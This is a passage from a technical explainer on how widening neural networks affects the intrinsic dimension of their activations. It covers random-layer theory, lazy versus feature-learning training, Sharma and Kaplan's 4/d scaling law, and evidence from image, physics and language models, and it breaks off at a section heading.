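It is difficult to choose the same scale for two layers. Using the 64th and 128th neighbours in both keeps the number of points constant, but the neighbourhoods may differ greatly in size. Using the same distance doesn't solve this, because each layer can rescale its activations arbitrarily. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, the speech model WavLM needed a different neighbourhood size in its early layers than in the rest.

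The same difficulty arises when comparing a narrow network with a wide one. Their activations could have the same true dimension and still give different estimates at every neighbourhood size tested, because a direction that varies weakly in one network may vary strongly in the other.

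## What should widening a network do to the dimension, in theory?

Widening a layer can raise the intrinsic dimension of its activations only while the layer is too narrow to hold the variation it receives. Beyond that point, theory predicts that most measures of dimension level off, even in a network with random weights. The level depends on the inputs and the measure, and in a trained network it also depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width.

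### Where width stops being the limit

A layer of n neurons produces vectors with n coordinates, so its activations can't have more than n dimensions. By the Lipschitz theorem, they also can't have more dimensions than the network's inputs. If the inputs have 50 dimensions, the activations have at most 20 dimensions in a layer of 20 neurons and at most 50 in a layer of 2,000. A narrow layer early in the network lowers the limit for every later layer, unless some connection bypasses it.

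Whitney's embedding theorem guarantees that any smooth 50-dimensional manifold fits into 100 coordinates without crossing itself. Training might not produce such an arrangement, but random weights already do fairly well. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, showed that one can approximately reconstruct the inputs from a random layer's outputs if the width is proportional to the inputs' intrinsic dimension. Their error bound is proportional to ω/√n, where n is the width and ω measures how far the set of inputs extends along random directions. For L clusters of dimension k, ω grows like √(k + log L). The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels, and quadrupling the width halves it.

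The linear dimension has only the first limit, because a nonlinear layer can bend a curve into new directions. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (2026) studies how wide a random layer must be to make the activation vectors of all training inputs linearly independent, so that training the last layer alone can fit any labels. The number of directions needed to contain the activations can therefore keep rising with width until it equals the number of inputs. The participation ratio need not rise with it, since most of those directions may hold almost no variance.

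### Distances in a random layer

Take a layer of n ReLU neurons without biases, and draw every weight from a standard normal distribution. Multiply the outputs by √(2/n) so that their typical length doesn't grow with width. For two inputs x and y, the squared distance between the activation vectors is then

(2/n) · Σ (ReLU(wᵢ·x) − ReLU(wᵢ·y))², where wᵢ holds the weights of neuron i.

This is an average over independent neurons, so it settles to a fixed value as n grows, with a random error that shrinks like 1/√n. For inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the value is

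2 − (2/π) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

This formula is based on a kernel, a function that gives the limiting dot product of the activation vectors for any pair of inputs. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) derives the version for neurons with random biases.

TwoNN, the Levina-Bickel estimator and Gride use only distances, so for a fixed set of inputs their estimates settle too, though not necessarily to the estimates for the inputs themselves. The last column below assumes that a point's two nearest neighbours are both at about the stated angle from it, as they are in high dimensions.

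| Angle to neighbours | Distance between inputs | Distance after the layer | TwoNN estimate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.174 | 0.171 | 1.02 |
| 30° | 0.518 | 0.488 | 1.07 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.884 | 1.17 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

An infinitely wide random layer shrinks long distances more than short ones, which pushes the ratio between the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours towards 1. This can raise the TwoNN estimate by a third without changing the true dimension. The effect is small when the sample is dense enough for neighbours to be close.

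According to the formula, the distance between nearby inputs barely changes, while the distance between two opposite inputs shrinks from 2 to 1.41. Giryes and colleagues state the opposite, that distances shrink most between inputs at small angles.

A narrow random layer can also flatten the data in some directions. About half the neurons are active for any input, and close to that input the layer acts as a random linear map. If the inputs have d dimensions and the layer has width n, this map stretches different directions by factors between about 1 − √(2d/n) and 1 + √(2d/n). With d = 50, the factors run from nearly 0 to 2 at a width of 100, from 0.68 to 1.32 at 1,000, and from 0.9 to 1.1 at 10,000. The flattened directions in the narrow layer may be too thin for a realistic sample to detect, like the thin side of the box in the previous section. Neighbour-based estimates should then keep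 rising with width for a while after the true dimension has stopped.

### The participation ratio of a random layer

The participation ratio depends only on dot products, so it converges as well. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. In an infinitely wide random ReLU layer without biases, two directions hold 84% of the variance, four hold 99%, and the participation ratio is 2.7. No finite number of directions contains the curve of activations exactly.

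How quickly the participation ratio approaches its limit follows from Chun and colleagues' rule for finite samples. Their term for the number of recorded neurons matters here even when every neuron is measured, because a random layer of n neurons is a random sample from the infinitely wide layer. With plenty of inputs,

1/PR(n) ≈ 1/PR(∞) + 1/n.

A narrow layer really does have a lower participation ratio, so the shortfall is a bias only if the aim is to estimate PR(∞). The table also gives the utilisation, the participation ratio divided by the width.

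| Width | PR if the limit is 50 | Utilisation | PR if the limit is 500 | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 33% | 83.3 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 4.8% | 333 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 49.8 | 0.5% | 476 | 4.8% |

If the limit is 500, the participation ratio of a network with random weights quadruples between widths of 100 and 1,000. A power law fitted to those two widths has an exponent of 0.6, even though the network is untrained, so such an exponent doesn't show that a network has learned to use its extra neurons at a diminishing rate. Falling utilisation doesn't show waste either, since it follows automatically once the participation ratio levels off. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network with an untrained one at every width.

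The formula assumes that the limit is large, that the activation vectors are similar in size to one another, and that the neurons' responses are too. It isn't reliable for the circle, where the limit is only 2.7. If some neurons respond much more strongly than others, Chun and colleagues' general version replaces n with a smaller effective number of neurons. With Gaussian weights and inputs spread evenly over 50 directions, this number is 96% of n, so the correction is small. If half the neurons never respond, it is n/2, and a layer of 100 neurons with a limit of 50 has a participation ratio of 25 instead of 33.

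The shortfall grows with depth. In a random network without nonlinearities, each layer of n neurons adds 1/n to the reciprocal of the participation ratio, so ten layers of 1,000 neurons would reduce a participation ratio of 50 to about 33. Widening the whole network shrinks all ten of these terms, so it can raise the last layer's dimension more than widening that layer alone would.

### Why the scaling of weights decides what training does

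Training may or may not move a wide network away from this random baseline. Suppose the network has one hidden layer and its output is a weighted sum of the n neurons' activations. If the activations have a size of about 1 and the output weights start at random values of about 1/√n, the output also has a size of about 1. To change that output by 1, training can shift every activation by about 1/√n so that the effects add up, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. Researchers call this lazy training, because each neuron barely changes when the network is wide. At a width of 10,000, each activation needs to shift by only about 1% of its typical size, and the shift needed shrinks to zero as the width goes to infinity.

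If the output weights start at about 1/n instead, then by the same calculation each neuron must shift by about 1, whatever the width. The activations must then adapt to the task, which is called feature learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that established this split. In deep networks the learning rates matter too, and researchers write each one as a constant multiplied by a power of the width. Every choice of powers that keeps training stable and non-trivial leads to one of the two behaviours. The neural tangent parameterisation gives lazy training, and the maximal update parameterisation (μP) gives feature learning.

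Under standard settings, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as the network widens, whereas under μP it stays nearly constant. If a researcher trains several widths with standard settings and one fixed learning rate, the wide networks may also be badly tuned or closer to lazy training. A difference in dimension would then reflect the training recipe as well as the width.

### What lazy training predicts

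Under lazy training, a layer should have nearly the same distances and kernel after training as before, so its dimension should also be the same. Its curve of dimension against width should match the random baseline.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that although each neuron's change vanishes as the width grows, the total change across the last hidden layer does not. They argue that the label "lazy", which implies that features barely move, is too simple. But dimension depends on how far the activation vector moves relative to its length. If n neurons each shift by 1/√n, the vector moves a distance of about 1, while its length is about √n. At a width of 10,000, it moves by about 1% of its length.

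The prediction also assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training examples. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, calculated what happens in a network with one hidden layer when the width and the number of examples grow in proportion. Training changes the kernel for any pair of inputs by only about 1/n. But the changes line up with the labels, so they add up over the training set and shift the distance between the two classes' average activations by a finite amount. In calculations with 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, this distance was greatest when the network's fit to its labels was somewhere between exact and very loose. The peak nearly disappeared with random labels, so it reflects something the network learned about the classes.

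When the network fits its labels exactly, the learned part of the kernel amounts to one extra direction. This direction separates the classes but holds only about 1/n of the variance, so a participation ratio would probably not detect it. A trained layer may therefore have learned something useful even if its participation ratio matches the random baseline.

### What feature learning predicts

Feature learning can change the limit. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When they scaled the output down, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. Scaling the output up left the weights almost unchanged, although the error still fell. If the clustering were perfect, the 200 neurons would be scaled copies of three, and the activations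 would span at most three linear dimensions at any width.

*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) reports a plateau of this kind in pairs of networks trained to capture what two views of the same data have in common. The participation ratio, computed here from the covariance between the two networks' outputs, levels off as the number of output coordinates grows past the number of shared variables.

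There is no general prediction that feature learning lowers the dimension. Training could suppress variation that the task doesn't need, or it could remove one dominant but irrelevant direction, such as overall brightness, and so spread the remaining variance more evenly. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, show that classes can also become easier to separate in other ways. They measure capacity, which is high when the classes stay linearly separable after a random projection to few dimensions. It is approximately

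(1 + 1/R²) / D,

where D is a dimension for the variation within each class and R is the size of that variation relative to the class's average. With D = 10, halving R from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5 without any change in dimension. In an image classifier, capacity rose more during training when the output scale favoured feature learning, while accuracy improved in both regimes.

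For a fixed task and dataset, the dimension should plateau as width grows in both regimes, but at different heights. Many theorists think of real networks as noisy approximations of infinitely wide ones. Simon and colleagues call this view the Discretization Hypothesis and describe it as unproven. If it holds, the 1/n correction might also apply to trained networks, with a limit set by the task. One could test this by plotting 1/PR against 1/n, which should give a straight line. But developers usually train larger models on more data, so the plateau may rise with width.

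### How wide must a layer be to separate classes?

Intrinsic dimension can also determine how much width a task requires. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, consider two classes that each fill an r-dimensional flat space through the origin and meet only there, like two crossing lines. No weighted sum of the input coordinates can be positive on one class and negative on the other, because each class contains both x and −x, which always get opposite signs. They prove that a single random layer fixes this with probability at least 1 − δ if its width is at least a constant times

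r³ · log(r/δ) / sin²θ,

where θ is the smallest angle between the two spaces. The number of input coordinates doesn't appear. Going from r = 10 to r = 20 multiplies the width by nearly nine when δ is 0.01. Earlier bounds, including the one in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, cover classes of almost any shape but grow exponentially with r in this setting.

The proof uses neurons that square their input instead of applying the ReLU. Each neuron gets an output weight of +1 if its input weight vector projects more strongly onto the first space and −1 if it projects more strongly onto the second. A neuron's squared output tends to be larger for points in the space its weight vector projects onto more strongly, and with enough neurons the weighted sum of squared outputs has the right sign at every point of both spaces.

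This width is sufficient but not necessary. On one r-dimensional space, every squared output is a weighted sum of the r(r + 1)/2 products of pairs of coordinates. Two spaces with r = 10 give 110 products in total, and 110 random neurons almost surely span them all. Some weighted sum of those neurons' outputs therefore separates the classes, though perhaps by a tiny margin. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the weights would tighten their bound. However wide the layer becomes, its activations span at most 110 linear dimensions, and their intrinsic dimension stays at 10.

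In experiments on synthetic data, the required width depended on r in a similar way for ReLU and squaring neurons. Real images give weaker support. With 10,000 training images, a linear classifier on random features reached near-perfect training accuracy at 2,048 to 4,096 neurons on both Fashion MNIST (784 pixel values per image) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the number of pixels hardly matters. But the number of images may explain much of the result, because a linear classifier with 4,096 features can typically fit random two-way labels for about 8,000 points. Their bound for ten classes is also far above the widths that worked, since it replaces r with 9r and so becomes 729 times larger, before accounting for the logarithm and the angle.

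Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, prove that two random ReLU layers can separate classes made of finitely many convex pieces, even if the pieces extend to infinity. With everything else fixed, the width that suffices for each layer grows at most linearly with the dimension of the space spanned by differences between the classes. But it can grow exponentially as the gap between the classes shrinks relative to their distance from the origin, or as the number of pieces rises.

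Random layers fail to separate some simple classes. Liu and Yang give the example of three parallel strips in the plane that start at one edge and run to infinity, with the middle strip in one class and the outer two in the other. The data have only two dimensions and the gap between neighbouring strips is 0.5, yet a random ReLU network of any fixed width and depth almost surely fails to separate them. A random weight vector is almost never exactly perpendicular to the strips, so for points far along them, position along the strip affects a neuron's input much more than the gap between strips does.

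## Does the dimension stay fixed as networks grow, and does it set how fast the loss falls?

In small networks trained on one task, the estimated dimension of the last hidden layer rises by only about 10% as the networks grow. Sharma and Kaplan's theory relies on this stability and holds that the dimension determines how quickly larger networks improve. The theory works well on artificial tasks but gives only a loose bound for language models, and several newer theories explain the same improvement without using the dimension.

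### From pieces of a manifold to a power law

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, such as the average squared error of a network's predictions. When data are plentiful, the loss on new examples often falls as a power of N, the number of parameters (mostly weights) in the network:

L ∝ N^(−α).

Researchers call this relationship a neural scaling law and α the scaling exponent. Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that α is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data as the network represents them. They published a revised version of this work in 2022 as *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*.

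Suppose the correct answer is a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. The possible inputs form a d-dimensional cube, which we can divide into N equal smaller cubes, approximating the function separately in each. Each small cube has sides of length s = N^(−1/d), because the N volumes of s^d must add up to 1. If the approximation is constant within each small cube, its error is proportional to s, and its squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d).

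A network of ReLU neurons can do better, because the function it computes is made of linear pieces. A linear piece can match the slope of the true function as well as its value, so the remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴:

L ∝ N^(−4/d).

The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The randomness of the data sets a minimum for this loss. When the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, the excess above that minimum is roughly a weighted sum of the squared differences between them, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

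| Dimension d | Exponent 4/d | Increase in parameters that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 9,700 times |
| 90 | 0.044 | about 6 million times |

In numerical analysis, a grid method of order a in d dimensions has an error exponent of a/d, and *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares the 4/d law to a method of order 4.

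To apply this argument to networks, Sharma and Kaplan further assume that the intrinsic dimension of the activations can replace the number of input coordinates, and that the number of pieces a network can adjust independently is proportional to N. They call the result conjectural. A deep ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than parameters, but it can't set them all independently.

### Why it is a bound, and why d must stay fixed

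The derivation limits how large the loss of a well-fitted network should be, so it gives a lower bound on the exponent, α ≥ 4/d. The loss can fall faster if the function is simpler than a typical function of d variables. For example, if the function depends linearly on half of the variables, cutting the cube along those variables doesn't reduce the loss. The network can then use all its pieces for the other half, even though the measured dimension still counts every variable.

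The measured dimension can also be higher than the one that matters for how fast the loss falls. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a network may compress different parts of the data in different layers, in which case no single layer compresses all of it. Transformers and other networks with residual connections may also superimpose several manifolds in one vector.

A power law with a constant exponent requires d to stay the same as N grows. If d rose in proportion to the logarithm of N, N^(−4/d) would be a constant and larger networks would be no better than small ones. Even a slow rise could matter. If d went from 10 to 11 while N went from 1,000 to 100,000, N^(−4/d) would fall with an average exponent of 0.31, although 4/d never drops below 0.36. (This is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out a constant that may itself depend on d.)

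The prediction also applies to width. In a network of fixed depth, N grows roughly as the square of the width once the layers are wide, so the loss should fall as the width to the power −8/d. A wider network would reduce the loss by dividing the same manifold more finely, without adding dimensions to it.

### Students that imitate teachers

Sharma and Kaplan tested the law on tasks whose dimension they could control. Their "teacher" was a network with random weights, 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 600 neurons. They set all but k of the inputs to zero, with k ranging from 2 to 19. Then they trained "student" networks of many sizes to reproduce the teacher's outputs, generating new random inputs throughout so that the students never ran out of data.

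For each teacher, the dimension d of a student's last hidden layer, estimated with TwoNN, was very close to 4/α, where α is the exponent fitted to the students' losses. This held for both squared error and cross-entropy. When students instead minimise the error raised to another power p, the theory predicts α = 2p/d. The fitted exponents agreed with this prediction in experiments using a teacher with a measured dimension of about 7.

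The measured dimension rose by about 10% from the smallest student to the largest. This is close to a direct test of width, because with more than five inputs the students with two hidden layers performed best, and those grew only by widening. But the layers were narrow, and one student that learned from a 15-input teacher had just 28 neurons in each hidden layer. If the narrowest layers flatten some directions too much for TwoNN to detect, we would expect a small rise even if the true dimension never changes.

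The exponents matched the estimated dimension better than the number of inputs. In a straight-line fit, the number of inputs rose by 5.48 for each unit of 1/α, instead of the predicted 4. Sharma and Kaplan thought the outputs of random teacher networks might barely depend on some inputs, so they generated 5,000 teachers, kept the least linear one, and repeated the experiment with up to nine inputs. The slope fell to 4.61, which supports their explanation, although it is still above 4.

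Estimation error may account for the rest, since the inputs fill a cube and TwoNN tends to underestimate the dimension of cubes. In that case the law would match a biased estimate. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that such errors could help the theory, because sparse regions of the data lower the estimated dimension but also contribute little to the average loss, so a network need not model them precisely.

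Measuring dimension at the last hidden layer also needs justification. A student trained with squared error outputs a single number, so its last hidden layer could hold only that number and have dimension 1. The estimated dimension would then not reflect how hard the function was to learn. The students' last hidden layers had many more dimensions than 1, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this.

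Sharma and Kaplan also trained a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They multiplied the number of channels in its three convolutional layers by factors from 1 to 13, which raised the parameter count from 5,408 to 70,160. The estimated dimension again rose by about 10%, and it matched 4/α quite well.

Widening the earlier layers of these networks barely changed the dimension of the last hidden layer, but that layer always had 64 neurons, so the experiment did not test what happens when the measured layer itself widens. The exponent is also less certain than in the teacher experiments, because even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones. On three other image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers), the losses followed a power law less clearly.

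### When the dimensions add up but the difficulty does not

The theory predicts that the measured dimension will not match the exponent when the target function splits into independent parts. Suppose the target is the sum of a function of three variables and a function of three others. The network needs all six variables, so its activations should have six dimensions. But it can learn the two functions in separate groups of neurons and add the results. Each group's problem is then three-dimensional, so the loss should fall as N^(−4/3) instead of the N^(−4/6) expected from six dimensions.

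Sharma and Kaplan built such functions from two kinds of teacher, one with three inputs and one with six. On their own, the three-input teachers had a 4/α value of 3.3, close to their measured dimension of 2.98, and the six-input teachers had a value of 4.9, close to their measured dimension of 5.31.

| Combined teacher | Predicted measured dimension (sum) | Predicted 4/α (largest part) |
|---|---|---|
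| 3 + 3 inputs | about 6 | about 3 |
| 3 + 3 + 3 inputs | about 9 | about 3 |
| 3 + 6 inputs | about 8 | about 5 |

The measurements agreed with both predictions in all three cases. With 3 + 6 inputs, the six-input part determines the exponent because its loss falls more slowly and eventually makes up nearly all of the total loss.

With three parts, a tenfold increase in parameters should divide the loss by about 22. Using only the measured dimension of 9, the predicted factor would have been 2.8. The experiment is good evidence for the theory's account of how networks learn. The same result shows that measured dimension isn't enough to predict the exponent, because one would also have to know how the task divides into parts, and nobody knows that for photographs or text.

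### When physics fixes the dimension

In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a realistic task whose dimension is known in advance. The networks predicted squared amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to produce a given outcome. If a collision produces n particles, the squared amplitude depends on 3n − 4 independent variables.

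For collisions that produce a Higgs boson and two top quarks, this gives five dimensions. TwoNN recovered that number from the last hidden layer of networks with 10,000 to a million parameters, as long as they were trained on more than about 100 examples. Its estimates were also close to the true dimension for most other collisions, though the errors were larger for some high-dimensional ones. The dimension therefore stayed nearly fixed as the networks grew a hundredfold. Bahl and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth constant and used μP, so the larger networks were wider and their learning rates were properly scaled.

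The exponents fit the 4/d law less well. Most of the comparisons use the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters, because networks with more than 10,000 parameters improved little as they grew. The same argument applies to data. If D examples are spread over a d-dimensional manifold, their spacing is proportional to D^(−1/d), and a network that is accurate to first order around each example has a loss proportional to D^(−4/d).

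The table gives results from the largest networks for collisions that produce a Z boson and one to four gluons. The last column is the dimension one would infer from the exponent.

| Gluons | True dimension | 4/d | Fitted exponent | 4 / fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 5.2 |

Improvement is indeed slower at higher dimension, and all four exponents satisfy the bound. But in the harder cases the exponent is about twice 4/d. Bahl and colleagues suggest that networks also capture some of the curvature around each training example, which the derivation does not include. For one process with two outgoing particles, a W and a Z boson, the exponent was about 1.7, below the predicted minimum of 2. The researchers attribute this to sharp peaks in the amplitude, where a linear approximation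 is poor.

For an eight-dimensional process, Bahl and colleagues estimated the exponent from two quick training runs and correctly predicted that about 17,000 examples would bring the loss down to 0.001. An exponent of 4/d would have given a prediction of 560,000.

### GPT-2 and the limits of the bound

Language models improve slowly with size. Sharma and Kaplan took an exponent α of about 0.076 from earlier measurements, which covered at least five orders of magnitude in the number of parameters N. If α were exactly 4/d, the dimension d would be about 53.

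To compare this with activations, they used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They chose the final layer because in earlier layers a token's vector also carries information the model uses to predict later words. Their estimate from separate texts was more than 90 dimensions. This is consistent with the bound, since the actual exponent is higher than 4/90 (0.044), but any dimension above 53 would also have been consistent.

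The estimates were roughly constant across layers except in the first, where they ranged from 50 to 80. Sharma and Kaplan noted that this matched the predicted 53 well but did not count it as support, because the first layer need not reflect what the model uses for its predictions. They offered several possible reasons for the gap in the final layer, including special structure in language and the residual stream mixing manifolds. Language may also divide into parts that the model learns separately, as in the combined teachers.

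For the tokens of a single passage, the estimate was only about 7. With that value, the bound would require an exponent of at least 0.57, more than seven times the real one, so the theory would fail. A good reason to prefer the estimate from separate texts is that the loss is an average over many texts. Even so, whether the theory holds depends on which set of activations one measures. Sharma and Kaplan concluded that a single intrinsic dimension may not describe the data well. They also measured only one size of GPT-2, so the experiment does not show whether the dimension stays fixed as language models grow.

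The figure of 53 is uncertain. The 4/d law describes how the loss approaches its floor, which for text is the unpredictability of the next word, but the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit that assumes no floor. For the Chinchilla models, a family of language models from 2022, a fit that allows for a floor gives an exponent of about 0.35, which corresponds to 11 dimensions. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, use 2/d instead of 4/d and infer about 5.7 dimensions for language from published exponents, without measuring any activations.

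The derivation would also be harder to justify if the dimension were as high as 53, because it assumes pieces small enough for the function to be nearly linear inside them. With a billion pieces, each cube would have a side of 10^(−9/53), or 0.68, of the manifold's width. Using 100,000 times as many pieces would shorten the sides by only about 20%. With 11 dimensions, a billion pieces would have sides of 0.15, which fits that assumption better.

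### When width matters but dimension does not

The 4/d law applies only when the size of the network limits its performance. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) call this the resolution-limited regime in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. They also describe a variance-limited regime, in which the network's width is already much larger than the number of training examples. As the network widens further, the difference between its loss and that of an infinitely wide network shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the dimension of the data.

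They tested this with about 100 training examples and much wider networks, subtracting the loss of the infinitely wide network in each case. The remaining loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent close to 1 across several datasets and architectures. Someone who widens a network on a small dataset may therefore find a clean power law whose exponent is unrelated to the data's dimension.

In the resolution-limited regime, Bahri and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times N^(−1/d), a much weaker bound than N^(−4/d). Raising the exponent from 1/d to 4/d requires further assumptions about smoothness. In their experiments on dataset size, the 4/d law held for student networks trained on teacher networks' outputs, but the relationship was "less clear" for standard image datasets.

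They also changed the inputs and the labels separately. Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 (a dataset similar to CIFAR-10) into fewer, broader ones did not visibly change the exponent, but adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. So the exponent seems to depend mainly on the images and much less on how they are labelled. The exponent also increased with width up to a critical width, which a fixed data dimension alone would not explain.

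Bahri and colleagues derived the same kind of law from the data's spectrum. For a very wide network under lazy training, suppose the kernel's i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−(1+c)). If the network can learn only the first N directions, its loss is roughly the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is proportional to N^(−c). If the kernel has t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional manifold, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), so c is at least t/d.

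In this version, the spectrum sets the scaling law, and dimension matters only because it affects the spectrum. The decay exponent of the eigenvalues is therefore more direct to measure than the dimension. The participation ratio is a poor substitute for the exponent because the loss depends on many small eigenvalues that barely affect the participation ratio. With t = 4 and d = 20, for example, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1.2). At that rate, the participation ratio barely grows with width, while the loss keeps falling as N^(−0.2).

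### Features that share space

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) explain the effect of width on loss without using a manifold. They start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (such as words or concepts) than it has neurons. The directions it uses for these features must therefore overlap, so each feature interferes slightly with the others.

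Their toy model compresses a long list of features, most of them zero, into m numbers and tries to recover the original list. If it represents only the most common features, the loss comes from the ones it ignores. When the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−b), with b above 1, this loss falls roughly as m^(−(b−1)). If the model instead represents every feature with overlapping directions, most of the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two typical directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for many different frequency distributions.

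Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the final matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, they found that the squared overlaps between vectors roughly follow 1/m. After allowing for a floor, the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Token frequencies have a b close to 1, so a model that ignored rare tokens would have an exponent near 0. Within the toy model, the data clearly support overlapping directions over ignoring rare tokens.

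But the match does not rule out a manifold. In the Chinchilla models, N grows as roughly the 2.5th power of the width, because the wider models are also deeper. A manifold of about 11 dimensions would also give a width exponent near 0.9. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that measurements of the final matrix don't establish why the loss falls throughout the network. It proposes testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

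This account involves the linear dimension of the token vectors but not the intrinsic dimension of the activations. If the vectors have equal lengths and we ignore centring, squared overlaps of 1/m give a participation ratio of about m. The token vectors therefore spread over more directions as the model widens, even if the intrinsic dimension of the activations stays the same.

### Scaling from the statistics of language

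Other theories begin with the text itself. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. This implies that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length (Heaps' law). Under further assumptions, part of the information in a passage also grows as a power of length (Hilberg's hypothesis), and a model with limited data or parameters can capture only some of that part, which leads to a power law for the loss.

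*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two measurable properties of text to predict how the loss falls as training data increases: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The prediction has no adjustable parameters and does not use a manifold dimension. That makes it easier to test than the 4/d law, which for GPT-2 is consistent with any dimension above 53. But it concerns data and does not directly explain how width affects the loss.

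*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trains models on random walks, which are sequences made by repeatedly stepping from one node of a graph to a neighbouring one. The loss follows a power law even when the data have no power-law structure. The paper argues that the manifold explanation doesn't seem to apply, because the sequences consist of discrete symbols with no obvious manifold.

That objection is strong against a manifold in the raw data, but a network can build its own manifold from discrete inputs. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku places whole-number character counts along a smooth curve. To find out whether such manifolds affect the scaling exponent, researchers would have to measure the dimension of the activations in models trained on different diagrams and check whether it predicts the models' exponents.

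Liu and colleagues allow that both explanations may hold. They split the part of the loss that depends on model size into a width term, caused by overlapping representations, and a depth term, caused by the limited processing the layers can do. They suggest that the depth term may behave like the fitting of functions or manifolds, and that it will matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added depth. If so, measured dimension could help predict the gains from making a model deeper, while the gains from widening it would depend on how much its features interfere. They did not study the depth term, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

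## What do the extra neurons in a widened layer add?

In image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, the extra neurons of a very wide last layer mostly repeat information that other neurons already carry. This repetition improves accuracy by averaging out noise. In the feed-forward layers of small language models, extra neurons do add linear directions of variation, but the number depends heavily on the measure and on details of the architecture.

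### Copies with independent noise

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested what the neurons of a wide layer contribute by removing most of them. Their main examples were a fully connected network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and two convolutional networks that classify the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and measured the error on new images without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random subsets of each size.

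Each neuron added to a small subset reduced the error sharply, but the gains slowed above a critical size. The error then approached that of an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks, and the remaining gap shrank as the inverse square root of the number of neurons. In this range, a random subset of a wide layer did about as well as a complete network trained at the subset's width.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical subset size | Subsets of that size in the layer | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
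|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 | 14 |

The critical size is also roughly the smallest at which a subset still classifies nearly all the training images correctly. Doimo and colleagues call a subset of at least this size a clone. Clones duplicate each other's information as groups, so no two neurons in the layer need to be alike. About 100 neurons chosen at random from the CIFAR-10 layer carry nearly all the information in the other 412.

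A second test supports this more directly. Doimo and colleagues tried to predict every neuron in the layer as a weighted sum of the neurons in a subset. For subsets above the critical size, the predictions explained almost all of the variance, and the small errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. Smaller subsets left larger, correlated errors, which means that many neurons shared something the subset didn't contain.

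This also limits the layer's linear dimension. If weighted sums of 100 neurons reproduce all 512 almost exactly, at most 100 directions account for nearly all the variance. This is better evidence against new dimensions than the intrinsic dimensions in the table, which Doimo and colleagues estimated only for their widest networks, not across widths. The prediction test can still miss low-variance directions, because it weights each neuron by its variance.

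### Why copies improve accuracy

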